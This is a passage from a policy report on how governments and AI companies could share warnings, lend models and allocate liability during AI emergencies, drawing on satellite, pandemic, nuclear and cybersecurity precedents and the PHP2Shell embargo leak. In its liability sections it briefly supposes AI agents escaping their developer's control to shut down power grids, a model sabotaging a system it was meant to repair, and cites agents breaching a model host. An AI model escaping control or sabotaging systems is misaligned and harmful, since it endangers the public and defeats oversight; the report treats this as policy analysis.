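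UN-SPIDER notes that registered users must request images within ten days of the disaster, and that members may still decline if they think other help would be more suitable.

### Users are not members

Becoming a member is much harder than becoming a user. Members must own or operate satellites, so even UNOSAT and UNOOSA are not members. Under Article VI of the founding text, a new member must also contribute significantly to the group's capacity and share the common costs. The Board has 180 days to make a recommendation, and every existing member must then agree.

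The International Charter also asks applicants for a plan describing their satellites and staff, and for the terms on which they would release data. If the Board likes the offer, members visit the site, train the applicant's staff and test whether they can deliver images on time. The process is meant to take no more than a year.

Keeping the two roles separate lets Somalia ask for images without offering anything comparable in return. This is safe because flood images are seldom of much use to an enemy, but an AI model that finds software weaknesses could help its user attack someone else. For sharing warnings, an AI arrangement could copy the Charter's open registration, but it would need further rules for lending capabilities.

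### Europe's two-tier system

The European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service also makes maps after disasters, and it divides its users into classes. Authorized users, who can trigger the service directly, are the European Commission's departments, the EU's diplomatic service, and national contact points in EU states and in other countries that take part in Europe's civil protection scheme. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, says each country has one authorized user, typically its civil protection authority.

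Associated users can trigger the service only through an authorized user. A Copernicus presentation lists local and regional authorities and intergovernmental organizations, including UN agencies, as associated users. UN-SPIDER's *Copernicus Emergency Management Service (EMS)* adds charities and other non-governmental organizations. Members of the public form a third class and can't trigger the service at all.

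Copernicus also considers the purpose of a request. It doesn't accept rapid-mapping requests connected with a conflict in which the EU has military operations, or requests concerning politically sensitive areas. The test is narrower for its slower maps, which are used in planning and reconstruction. UN-SPIDER's *Copernicus Risk and Recovery Mapping* reports that the service rejects a request if someone would probably use the results for tactical or operational activities that harm the security of the EU, its members or its partners.

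That second test would suit AI better than a ban on politically sensitive places. It depends on how the help is likely to be used, so officials could refuse a government a powerful model and still warn it about a flaw in its hospital software. However, they would have to guess the government's intentions, while a ban on politically sensitive places is quick to apply.

### Help in return for sharing

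The Charter's users give nothing in advance. In public health, governments have tried a different bargain, in which countries that share dangerous viruses get a claim on the vaccines that companies make from them.

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries send flu viruses with pandemic potential to a network of public laboratories, which passes them to manufacturers. In return, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, manufacturers that use the network make an annual payment, and companies sign supply contracts in advance that commit them to provide WHO with a percentage of the vaccines, antiviral drugs and tests they make in the next flu pandemic. Companies choose from a menu of commitments. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* lists donating 10 per cent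 of real-time vaccine production as one option.

After fifteen years, the framework has brought in $350 million and more than 100 supply contracts, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts cover about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. The money has paid for laboratories and training, but the vaccine promises are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. In a pandemic, a government might block the export of doses made in its country.

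The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend this bargain to other pathogens. During Covid-19, countries that shared samples and data often had to wait for vaccines, and The Peninsula reports that developing countries didn't want to repeat the experience. Article 12 therefore puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make about 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. The agreement's text, in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), leaves the details to an annex.

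That annex is still unfinished, and the agreement can't take effect without it. WHO had expected to put it to the World Health Assembly in 2026. After two weeks of talks that ended on 13 November 2026, negotiators were aiming for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that their Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits.

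*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates were still discussing basic questions in September, such as which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. African countries want a "federated model", in which samples and data stay with the country or region and a manufacturer must sign contracts before it gets access. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan's reply to the view that companies could find genetic sequences elsewhere: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back."

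In AI incidents, logs and pieces of malicious code are a rough equivalent of the virus sample. A hospital under attack could share them to help an AI company block the attacker and help other hospitals find the same intruder, but it might keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of lawsuits. A promise of help could persuade it to share, so Pakistan's argument applies here too.

The slow negotiations are a reason not to copy the whole bargain. Article 12 requires every part of the system to start at the same time, so a dispute over one part delays all of them. An AI arrangement could begin exchanging warnings while governments were still negotiating who may borrow a model. Poorer countries might fairly object that wealthy countries would get their data immediately, while the promised help would come only later. To partly meet this objection, the arrangement could include a small guarantee from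 the first day that whoever sends in evidence of an attack gets back an analysis of it and any available fix.

Past contributions should not decide who gets help in an emergency. A country with few computer experts may have had nothing to share, and checking its record would delay help during an attack. The Pandemic Agreement would distribute products according to risk and need, regardless of who supplied the sample. The Charter requires users to give something back afterwards, by reporting how they used the images and assessing the result. After an AI incident, such a report could include the technical evidence that other countries need.

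### Who would make the request for AI

The Charter's entry rules work fairly well as a test for AI. The requester should have a national mandate and be able to use the help it receives.

A civil protection agency has the mandate to respond to emergencies, but it may not know what to do with a sample of malicious code. An AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would understand the sample, but few countries have one, and these institutes normally do research rather than answer emergency calls. A national cyber response team comes closest to having both the mandate and the expertise. Most countries have such a team, and these teams already exchange technical warnings with their counterparts abroad.

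The response team would be a poor choice for some AI emergencies. If a model has helped someone make a pathogen, health officials need the information first. If a developer has lost control of a system, the AI institute may be the only office that can judge the developer's account. The Charter lets a country have more than one authorized user, whereas Copernicus prefers a single one, which avoids contradictory requests. An AI arrangement could name the response team as the lead and let each country register a second office. That office could also request help if an attack had disabled the response team.

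Countries with no response team would need a sponsor. The Charter's figures suggest using an international body, since 26 requests came through the UN in 2024 and only two through another country. But UNOSAT's staff also manage activations and make maps, as well as forwarding requests. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that helps countries set up cyber response teams, would be a natural sponsor for AI if it had engineers on duty who could examine an attack. Without them it would only add a step, and a neighbour's response team might be the better choice, especially if it spoke the same language.

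A protocol could let a company or hospital ask for help directly, since the victim usually knows first and officials in its government may be asleep or unwilling to admit the attack. But a caller who claims to be a hospital's head of security is hard to verify, and could be an attacker seeking information or access to a model. Governments would also want to rank competing requests if fifty hospitals needed help at once.

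Copernicus has a useful compromise. Local bodies normally go through their national contact point, but UN-SPIDER's *EC Copernicus Emergency Management Service* says requesters who are not authorized can also apply to the EU's emergency coordination centre. Hospitals and companies that run vital services could register in advance and send a request to the national team and the international operator at the same time. The operator could send existing warnings and fixes immediately. Lending a model would need confirmation from the national team, or from a sponsor if the team had not replied within, say, an hour.

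### A poor country and a rival state

Two cases show how possible designs differ. In one, an automated attack is shutting down hospitals in a poor country with a four-person response team and no registered user. In the other, a rival of the countries that host the leading AI companies asks for help after an attack on its power grid.

In an arrangement for allies only, members would quickly refuse the rival's request. Leaks would be less likely because fewer governments would take part, and providers of AI models might find it easier to agree. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations a restricted model for securing software, both began with chosen partners. But the poor country would have to look for a well-connected friend in the middle of a disaster, as many countries did before 2012. The allies wouldn't see the evidence from its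 hospitals, and the attacker could use the country's computers against them next.

A universal arrangement with graded access would let every country register but offer different levels of help. Every country would get warnings and fixes. At the next level, the provider's engineers would run a model on a country's behalf and send it the findings. Only a few vetted teams would use the model themselves. The poor country would do fairly well, since its four exhausted people have more use for a list of repairs than for direct access to the model, but it would still need a sponsor to make the request.

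A rival state would get warnings and fixes, which is sensible when both sides run the same software. Warnings about flaws that have no fix yet would have to wait for one or contain only advice on protection. Help from foreign engineers would be difficult for both governments, because engineers who look for weak points in a power grid learn where they are, so the rival might never ask for it.

Countries have to be graded when they register, because a debate about a country's trustworthiness could outlast the attack. Governments at the lowest level would resent their grade, much as African negotiators resent a health system that they suspect would take samples first and send benefits later. Publishing the criteria and giving governments a way to move up would help. The criteria should reward secure handling of shared material as well as friendship with the provider's government.

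With regional sponsors, the poor country would call people who knew its systems and could handle many attacks themselves, as Sentinel Asia handles most disasters without the Charter. A country whose region had no capable sponsor would be no better off, and one attack across a whole region could overwhelm its sponsor. The rival could also find a sponsor among its friends, or act as one. Providers would then want to check the sponsor's requests, which would take time.

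Universal registration with graded access is the best option, with regional and UN sponsors as a second way to ask for help. The allies-only rule still makes sense for the top level of access, where the recipient operates a powerful model itself. Even a rival should get an answer within a fixed time, so that it can look for help elsewhere if refused.

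## Who bears the loss when emergency help goes wrong

An analyst may mark a washed-out bridge as passable on a disaster map and delay an ambulance by an hour, or the map may never arrive. Article 5.4 of the International Charter Space and Major Disasters requires a body that calls for help to confirm that no legal action will be taken against the members over injury, damage or financial loss. The rule covers the "execution or non-execution" of anything due under the Charter, so it applies both to faulty help and to help that never arrives.

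A borrowed AI model could do more direct damage than a map, because it may rewrite the software a hospital runs on. Few companies would lend one without knowing who pays if it makes things worse.

### What the Charter's users give up

The members need protection for failing to act because they promise only their best endeavours, and satellites break down, clouds block the view and software fails. In many legal systems a stranger has no duty to rescue anyone, but someone who has offered to help may acquire a duty if others rely on the offer and stop looking elsewhere. Without the waiver, an agency that joined the Charter could be worse off in court than one that stayed out. AI providers would face the same problem, since a company with one team of engineers and twenty requests can't respond to them all at once.

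The promise is limited, though, because it comes from the body that makes the request. In about half of the 2024 activations, that body was not the affected country's own authorized user, so that country's government may have promised nothing.

The promise doesn't bind the victims either. A promise ordinarily binds only those who make it, and a disaster agency has no general power to sign away a citizen's right to sue. No agency could guarantee that nobody will sue without new legislation, although the wording is loose enough to be read that way. Article 5.4 also doesn't include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the members' costs if someone else sues them.

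The waiver protects only "the parties", meaning the space agencies and operators that have signed the Charter. It does not cover the universities that draw many of the maps, or commercial suppliers such as Maxar, unless they have separate terms. *Terrestrial Environmental Data Obtained from Space* (Raymond, Shackelford and colleagues, 2026) adds that the Charter is not legally binding. A court might still hold a user to a signed undertaking, but it would be enforcing that undertaking rather than the Charter.

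These gaps probably matter little for satellites, because a lawsuit over a bad map would be hard to win. Someone whose house was destroyed by a flood would have to show that a better map would have saved it. Courts also often refuse to hear claims against foreign states and their agencies. But a private AI company has no such immunity, and computer logs may record which command shut down a system.

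### The nuclear treaty's indemnity

Governments wrote a firmer rule within five months of the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986. It is Article 10 of the IAEA's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* (1986). (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which passes on requests for help under the treaty.) Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the state that asked for help must:

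- bring no legal proceedings against the helper
- deal with any claims that other people bring against the helper
- hold the helper harmless, so that those claims cost it nothing
- compensate the helper for staff who die or are injured, and for lost or damaged equipment

The rule covers death, injury, and damage to property or the environment that occur within the requesting state's territory in the course of the assistance. It protects the helping state and any people or companies acting on its behalf. An AI company that helped at its government's request would be protected, but probably not one that volunteered.

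An indemnity treats victims better than a bare waiver. If a foreign team contaminates a farmer's field, the farmer can still claim compensation, and the farmer's own government pays it. The helper is also better off, because the indemnity covers claims by people who never agreed to waive them.

Article 3 helps explain why the requesting state pays, since it puts that state in overall charge of the assistance on its territory, while the helper appoints someone to supervise its own staff and equipment from hour to hour. This reasoning fits AI less well under hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's computers. The requesting government can decide what to ask for, but only the provider can inspect, correct or switch off the model.

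The indemnity in the main text has one exception, for "wilful misconduct by the individuals who caused" the harm, so it covers even gross carelessness. The exception would need rewriting for AI, because a model that sabotaged the system it was supposed to repair is not obviously an "individual", and it could do so without anyone at the company intending the damage. Drafters would have to decide whose intention counts. A simpler test would be whether the provider knew, or ought to have known, that the model was unsafe for the job.

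Paragraph 4 excuses the requesting state from applying these rules "to its nationals or permanent residents". This probably refers to people working for the helper, because Article 8 uses almost the same words to withhold immunities from nationals who do so. If it also referred to victims, the exception would cover most of them. A company with engineers from the requesting country should settle beforehand whether the exception applies to them.

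The indemnity's main weakness is that a state may declare that it isn't bound by it, or that it won't apply it in cases of gross negligence. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* lists about 127 states as parties, and 24 of them, including France, India, Canada, South Korea and Spain, have rejected the whole indemnity. Austria, China, Denmark, Finland, Italy and Pakistan are among those that exclude only gross negligence. Sweden reserves the right to recover money from a helper who causes damage intentionally or through gross negligence.

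If a state has opted out of the indemnity, the United States considers itself bound towards that state only to the same extent. France has opted out, so if either country asked the other for help after an accident, it would owe no indemnity.

So almost a fifth of the parties would have to negotiate terms during an accident or ask foreign teams to work at their own risk. The opt-outs suggest that many governments don't want to pay for mistakes foreign teams make on their territory. An AI arrangement could exclude gross negligence from the start, which would meet China and Italy's objection but might not satisfy France or India, whose declarations go further.

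### Legal protection for sharing a warning

Sending a warning also carries risks. A company that tells its competitors about an attack may worry about competition law, and a customer may sue if the warning revealed the customer's data. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses both risks for warnings about threats to computer systems.

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), a court must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for monitoring a network, or for sharing or receiving a "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure", if the company followed the Act's rules. An indicator might be the address of a malicious website, and a defensive measure might be a filter that blocks it. The Act does not require companies to share information or to act on what they receive, so a small firm can receive hundreds of alerts without becoming liable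 under the Act for those it ignores.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat information or provide "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat, so two rival AI companies could work together against an attack. State and local regulators may not use information they receive under the statute to take action against a company's lawful activity. In return, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat before sharing an indicator.

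The liability protection is unusually broad. A version of the bill in the Cyber Policy Portal database would have allowed lawsuits over gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the enacted liability section has no such exception.

The Act is nevertheless too narrow for an international AI arrangement. It authorizes companies to share with the federal government and with "non-Federal" bodies, but the U.S. Code (2023) excludes any foreign power from the second group. An American developer that warned a foreign response team directly would therefore fall outside the sharing provision. It could instead warn the US government under the Act, but officials might not pass the warning on, and the extra step would take time in an emergency.

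The Act also covers only some AI incidents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), it doesn't specifically address AI. The theft of a model's weights would count as a threat to a computer system, but a chatbot helping someone make ricin would not obviously count. The statute's definitions, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also exclude conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and AI companies often discover misuse as a violation of their terms.

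The Act allows a company to operate a defensive measure on somebody else's system with written consent. However, its protection from liability is clearer for sending a patch than for installing one. The Congressional Research Service lists protective actions among the activities that the Act shields, but the Act's liability section mentions only monitoring, sharing and receiving.

Companies have also been unable to rely on the Act staying in force. It expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and it then lapsed again for several days. President Trump signed the next renewal on 3 February. It applied retroactively from the first expiry and ran to 30 September 2026, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015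 Through September* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reports that a funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December.

The Act is in force until that day. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November to extend it for ten years through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version doesn't. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech. His complaint is about past work by the federal cybersecurity agency and has little to do with sharing threat data.

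The retroactive renewal protected companies that had kept sharing during the lapses, but they could not have counted on it at the time. After the first revival, Cybersecurity Dive suggested that a two-month extension might not be enough to persuade firms that had stopped sharing to resume. There are no figures for how much sharing fell. Even so, it would be unwise to rest an international arrangement on one country's temporary law. At the least, messages sent while a member's law is in force should stay protected after it expires.

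### Reporting without confessing

The 2015 Act encourages companies to report attacks by others. Reporting their own failures is harder, because a regulator may treat the report as an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes the principle that reporting a serious incident is not such an admission.

Governments give up almost nothing by adopting this principle, and it removes one easy excuse for delay. But it protects only the act of reporting, so it would give limited reassurance to a lawyer whose client had caused a grave incident. A regulator could still investigate the facts in the report and fine the company for them, and victims could use those facts if they obtained them.

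A safe harbour goes further by protecting those who report early and candidly from some penalties. In September 2026 the research organization GovAI recommended in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that governments pilot safe harbours for AI developers. A pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows whether developers would report more incidents or only seek protection for those about to become public anyway.

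The objection to a safe harbour is that a company could escape penalties just by reporting an incident. How serious this problem is depends largely on what the safe harbour covers. Governments can waive their own fines while preserving injured people's right to compensation, and can withdraw the protection from a company that left out important facts or withheld them for a month. Near misses are the best place to start, because there are no victims who could lose out.

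If a developer reports to California under a safe harbour and California passes the report to Brussels, that safe harbour does not bind European regulators. Members of an AI arrangement would therefore have to honour one another's safe harbours, or at least agree not to punish a company on the basis of a report that reached them through the emergency channel.

### When the helper caused the emergency

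An AI company may have caused the emergency it is helping to end, unlike a space agency that photographs a flood. GovAI cites a case in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose that another developer's agents escape in a similar way and begin shutting down power grids, and that only the developer can read their logs and predict what they will do next. If governments had to sign a blanket waiver before the developer would help, the waiver would also cover the harm from the blackout itself. The developer would then have less reason to prevent another escape, and people who had lost heating or the use of medical equipment could claim compensation only from their own government, if from anyone.

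The usual reply is that the waiver can cover the assistance alone, and both agreements support this. Article 5.4 of the Charter applies only to what members do or fail to do under the Charter, so it does not cover the disaster itself.

In the nuclear case, the Convention narrowed the protection that earlier IAEA guidelines on mutual assistance had offered helpers. The guidelines would have protected a helper from liability for damage caused by the accident as well as by the help, with no exception for wilful misconduct. The Convention covers only harm done in the course of assisting. The change matters if the helper is also the source of the accident. A country can ask for help with an accident that began abroad, so a country downwind of a burning reactor might call on the reactor's own government. On their face, the guidelines would have protected that government from claims over the fallout,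 although they left other treaties and national law untouched. The Convention would protect it only from claims over harm done while helping.

The reply is sound, but it would fail if the waiver copied the Charter's phrase about "non-execution". Suppose the developer notices at noon that its agents have escaped its control and doesn't cut them off until midnight. Its lawyers could call those twelve hours a delay in giving help, which such a waiver would excuse, while the grid's owners would call them a failure to control a dangerous product. The waiver should therefore exclude anything the provider already had a duty to do, starting with stopping its own model.

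Harm can also have more than one possible cause. If a control system fails while the rogue agents and the borrowed model are both changing it, investigators may be able to tell from the logs which was responsible, but the developer holds those logs. An arrangement could require the provider to record the state of a system before changing it and to keep a record of every command. If the provider's own model started the emergency, harm of uncertain origin could count as part of the original incident.

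A developer whose system caused the incident might respond to such a rule by refusing to help. But it has a reason to help that a space agency lacks, because every extra hour of blackout adds to what it may owe. A company with no part in the incident lacks that reason too and could lose a great deal by getting involved, so it should get the most generous protection from liability. The responsible developer's protection could cover only honest mistakes in the repair work.

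Misuse by a customer is harder to classify. When state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for spying in 2025, Anthropic did not intend it, but lawyers could argue for years about whether it should have stopped them sooner. The arrangement can leave such questions open as long as it keeps claims over the original incident as they stood before the help began.

### A patch that shuts down a hospital

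Suppose attackers are moving through a hospital's network. The national response team asks for help, and an American company with no part in the attack provides hosted access to a model. The model writes an urgent patch. The hospital's staff test it for ten minutes and install it, and it locks every doctor out for two days. The hospital loses $4 million. A patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another city, and the family claims $1 million.

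| Rule | If the hospital is private | If the state owns the hospital | The patient's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Charter | It can sue the company | The state probably bears the loss | It can sue the company |
| Nuclear Convention | The requesting state pays any successful claim | The state bears the loss | The requesting state pays any successful claim |
| Ordinary negligence law | It can sue the company | The state can sue the company | It can sue the company |

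The Charter's rule would do little for the company here, even if the company had joined as a party. The response team has promised not to sue, but the $4 million loss isn't the team's. The family and the hospital, if it is private, have made no such promise, so their claims can go ahead under ordinary negligence law, and nobody has agreed to cover the company's costs. If the state owns the hospital, a court may treat the team's promise as the state's own.

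In a negligence case, the claimants must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable provider would have taken in an emergency, and thereby caused their loss. The company would argue that the attackers were about to lock the same network anyway, so the patch caused little of the damage. It would also blame the ten-minute test. Many countries divide damages according to fault, so if a court held the company 60 per cent responsible, the hospital would recover $2.4 million of its $4 million loss and bear the rest. The hospital's contract with the company might reduce that payment further. Some countries restrict claims for purely financial loss, and some hold the maker of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness.

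Under the nuclear rule the same court might reach the same figures, but the requesting government would pay them. That assumes the company was acting on behalf of the US government and the hospital's country has not opted out, as France has. A country with China's reservation would pay for an ordinary mistake by the company but not for gross negligence. If the patch spread to a laboratory across the border, the indemnity would not cover the laboratory's loss, because the harm would be outside the requesting state's territory. Software crosses borders more easily than a radiation team, so an AI version should cover harm in any member country.

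If the company had sent the patch to a private hospital, the 2015 Act might require an American court to dismiss the hospital's suit because it concerned the sharing of a defensive measure. A state-run hospital might count as part of a foreign power and fall outside the Act. Either hospital could still sue in its own country, where the Act has no force.

The nuclear rule works best for a company deciding in an emergency whether to help, because the company knows in advance that an honest mistake won't ruin it. But the rule is hard on the government, which has just suffered an attack and must also pay for its rescuer's error. A poor country might be unable to pay, which would give the company reason to doubt the indemnity. The countries that host the main AI companies could back the indemnity with a common fund. Providers could bear the first part of any loss, say $500,000, so that they still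 have a reason to test their patches.

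## Keeping shared material from being misused or leaked

A provider that no longer fears a lawsuit may still hesitate to help, because it can't control what happens to its material after sending it. Under Article 5.4 of the Charter, the requesting body must therefore promise to "use the supplied information only for the purposes defined with the Secretariat" and to report afterwards on what it did with the material.

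The International Charter Space and Major Disasters is loosely drafted. It defines "information" as data that members have already processed, and it has a separate term for raw data. The duty to report covers both, but the limit on use mentions only information, so a user could argue that raw images are unrestricted. Like the promise not to sue, the limit on use binds only the requesting body, even though the finished maps also go to fire brigades and relief workers. Article 5.4 sets no penalty for a breach, although it lets the secretariat or the Board add further conditions.

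Image owners separately protect their images through licences. In the International Charter's report for 2024, for example, an image of that year's floods in Spain carries a notice reserving all rights. Such licences mainly protect a company's sales and are unlikely to deter someone with hostile plans. These light controls are enough for the Charter because flood maps rarely help anyone cause a flood.

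### Leaving out war

The Charter's text never mentions war, which is excluded only because it is neither a natural phenomenon nor a technological accident. The exclusion depends on a disaster's cause, so the Charter can still cover natural disasters and technological accidents in war zones. In August 2024, during Sudan's civil war, map-makers charted the flood from the broken Arbaat Dam.

The exclusion helps keep rival governments in the same arrangement, but it leaves out people who need the same maps. A relief convoy needs to know which bridges are still standing, whether the damage came from a flood or a missile. UNOSAT fills part of the gap and has mapped damaged buildings in Ukraine and Gaza, among other places, but it can't use the Charter's free images for that work.

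Private companies fill much of the rest. Soon after Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked commercial satellite operators for images, especially radar images that show the ground through cloud. Much of what Ukraine then received came through the US government, which buys commercial images and shares them with allies on an online portal. In March 2025 the US suspended Ukraine's accounts on that portal for several days while pressing it to negotiate, although Ukraine had not misused the images. An AI arrangement that depends on companies in one or two countries would be open to the same pressure, so it should list the grounds for cutting off a user and exclude foreign policy from them.

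An AI arrangement could not copy the war exclusion, because many AI emergencies will be attacks, and some of the attackers will work for governments. An exclusion based on cause would also force the officer on duty to decide who was behind an attack, which can take investigators months. Excluding certain uses, as Copernicus does for its slower maps, would be easier, because members could send out a repair without first identifying the attacker.

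### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Warnings about software are harder to share safely than maps because a description of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers exploit it as well as help defenders fix it. A report on a failed AI safeguard may likewise have to explain how a user got round it. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by more than 70 per cent of websites by some estimates, show how quickly such information can leak. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a website's server.

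The first signs appeared in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in years. PHP's security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had drawbacks, and the team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began another audit under Patch the Planet. This OpenAI programme gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). Calif reported privately on 11 August that attackers could exploit the old weakness, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack on 24 August, as did OpenAI on 18 September.

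Most websites get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which have to build the repair to PHP's code into their own packages (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). The PHP team gave distributors the patch early under an embargo, a promise to publish nothing before an agreed time. It also worked with Cloudflare and other makers of web firewalls so that they could protect sites that would be slow to update. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo (quoted in Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*).

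The flaw stayed secret for more than two months. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told the software distributor Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his staff found the flaw themselves that night, using an advanced AI model and a basic prompt. Moussouris (2026) concludes in *PHP2Shell* that a "hint is a disclosure in skilled hands".

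The team had planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on the Tuesday, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. The team brought the release forward by a day, but could not publish at once because distributors were still packaging the fix. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif deleted the video, but that copies kept circulating and, in the Foundation's view, helped others to develop attacks. Chainguard published software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, while everyone else had to wait until about 14:00.

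Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, some of them before the patches came out. In Japan, banks went offline.

### What attackers managed to do

Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, reports that Amazon later found attack attempts dating back to 17 October, three days before the catalogue numbers leaked. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that by 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) Most of the attack code in circulation worked only under laboratory conditions.

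The first solid evidence that the attack worked came from Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, who recorded 35 break-ins on unpatched decoy servers he had set up, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. He had deliberately made the servers easy targets, so this showed that the attack was real but not that it would work everywhere. As of 26 October, there was still no mass exploitation.

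Three days later, the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). Another firm, Dream, described a more serious case in which a suspected China-linked group combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw and took full control of 25 servers, breaching a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) adds that the attackers had help from AI.

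The repair was incomplete. On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and one of the patches completed the earlier repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The flaws did turn out to be harder to exploit than people feared, but the small number of known break-ins is weak evidence of an overreaction. Nobody can break into a site that its owner has patched or switched off, and there is no way to tell how many attacks the alarm prevented. The security firm Trail of Bits also had a working attack that it kept to itself. Its chief executive called it "production-grade", meaning it worked against ordinary servers under normal load. If criminals had built the same thing in the first week, the shutdowns would probably look cautious now.

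### Who may end an embargo

Chainguard's early release caused the most bitter argument. Lorenc says Chainguard released early because his team had found the flaw and built an attack with little effort, much about the fix was already public, and several other vendors in the group had confirmed attacks in the wild. Adermann replies that those vendors had seen only probing and attempted break-ins. Lorenc also says he told the group immediately, while Adermann says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team.

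The Foundation complains that anyone could take Chainguard's version apart and study the fix while other PHP users were still waiting for theirs. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it, because somebody is always probing.

Barnes has the stronger argument about the evidence, since the Foundation's security team had found no working attack by the time of the release. But Lorenc makes a strong point about effort. If a distributor can find the flaw overnight from a passing remark, a criminal group can too, and each further day of silence protects people less. A three-month embargo might have been sensible in 2008, but an embargo may now be safe for only a few days after the first rumour.

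A rule that everyone had accepted beforehand would have made the dispute smaller. Members of an AI arrangement could agree, for example, that an embargo ends early once two of them have each captured proof of a successful break-in, and that one duty officer makes the decision within an hour. Every member would then release the embargoed material at the same moment. The rule should also cover leaks, since waiting for a victim is unreasonable when working attack code is already public.

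### Labels and stages

The easiest way to control the spread of shared material is to label it. Cybersecurity teams around the world use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share something. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Who may see the material |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
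| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community |
| Clear | Anyone |

Labels prevent careless forwarding, and most response teams already know them, so an AI arrangement could use them from the first day. But they depend on good faith, and they govern only who sees the material. An intelligence service could use a warning labelled red to break into a foreign ministry and still comply with the label, as long as it showed the warning to no one. Labels therefore need to be paired with a limit on use like the one in Article 5.4. They also do little to prevent leaks in conversation, and a remark seems to have been all Chainguard needed.

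Staged release limits how many people know the secret at each point. The PHP repair went from a few developers to the distributors and firewall companies, and then to the public. Without the middle stage, attackers could have studied the patch while most websites had no way to install it. But every recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If each of 100 vendors independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them keep it is about 37 per cent (0.99^100). With 20 vendors, it is about 82 per cent.

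Given these numbers, an arrangement between governments has to balance two risks. If a hundred countries receive every warning at once, one of them will probably leak or exploit it, but if only ten receive it early, the others will suspect those ten of using the delay to spy on them. A compromise would be to limit early warnings to the people needed for each incident, meaning those who write the fix and those who distribute it. Governments would all be told at the same time, once there was a fix for them to install. The governments that host the AI companies would dislike this because they are used to hearing first.

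### Sending the repair without the explanation

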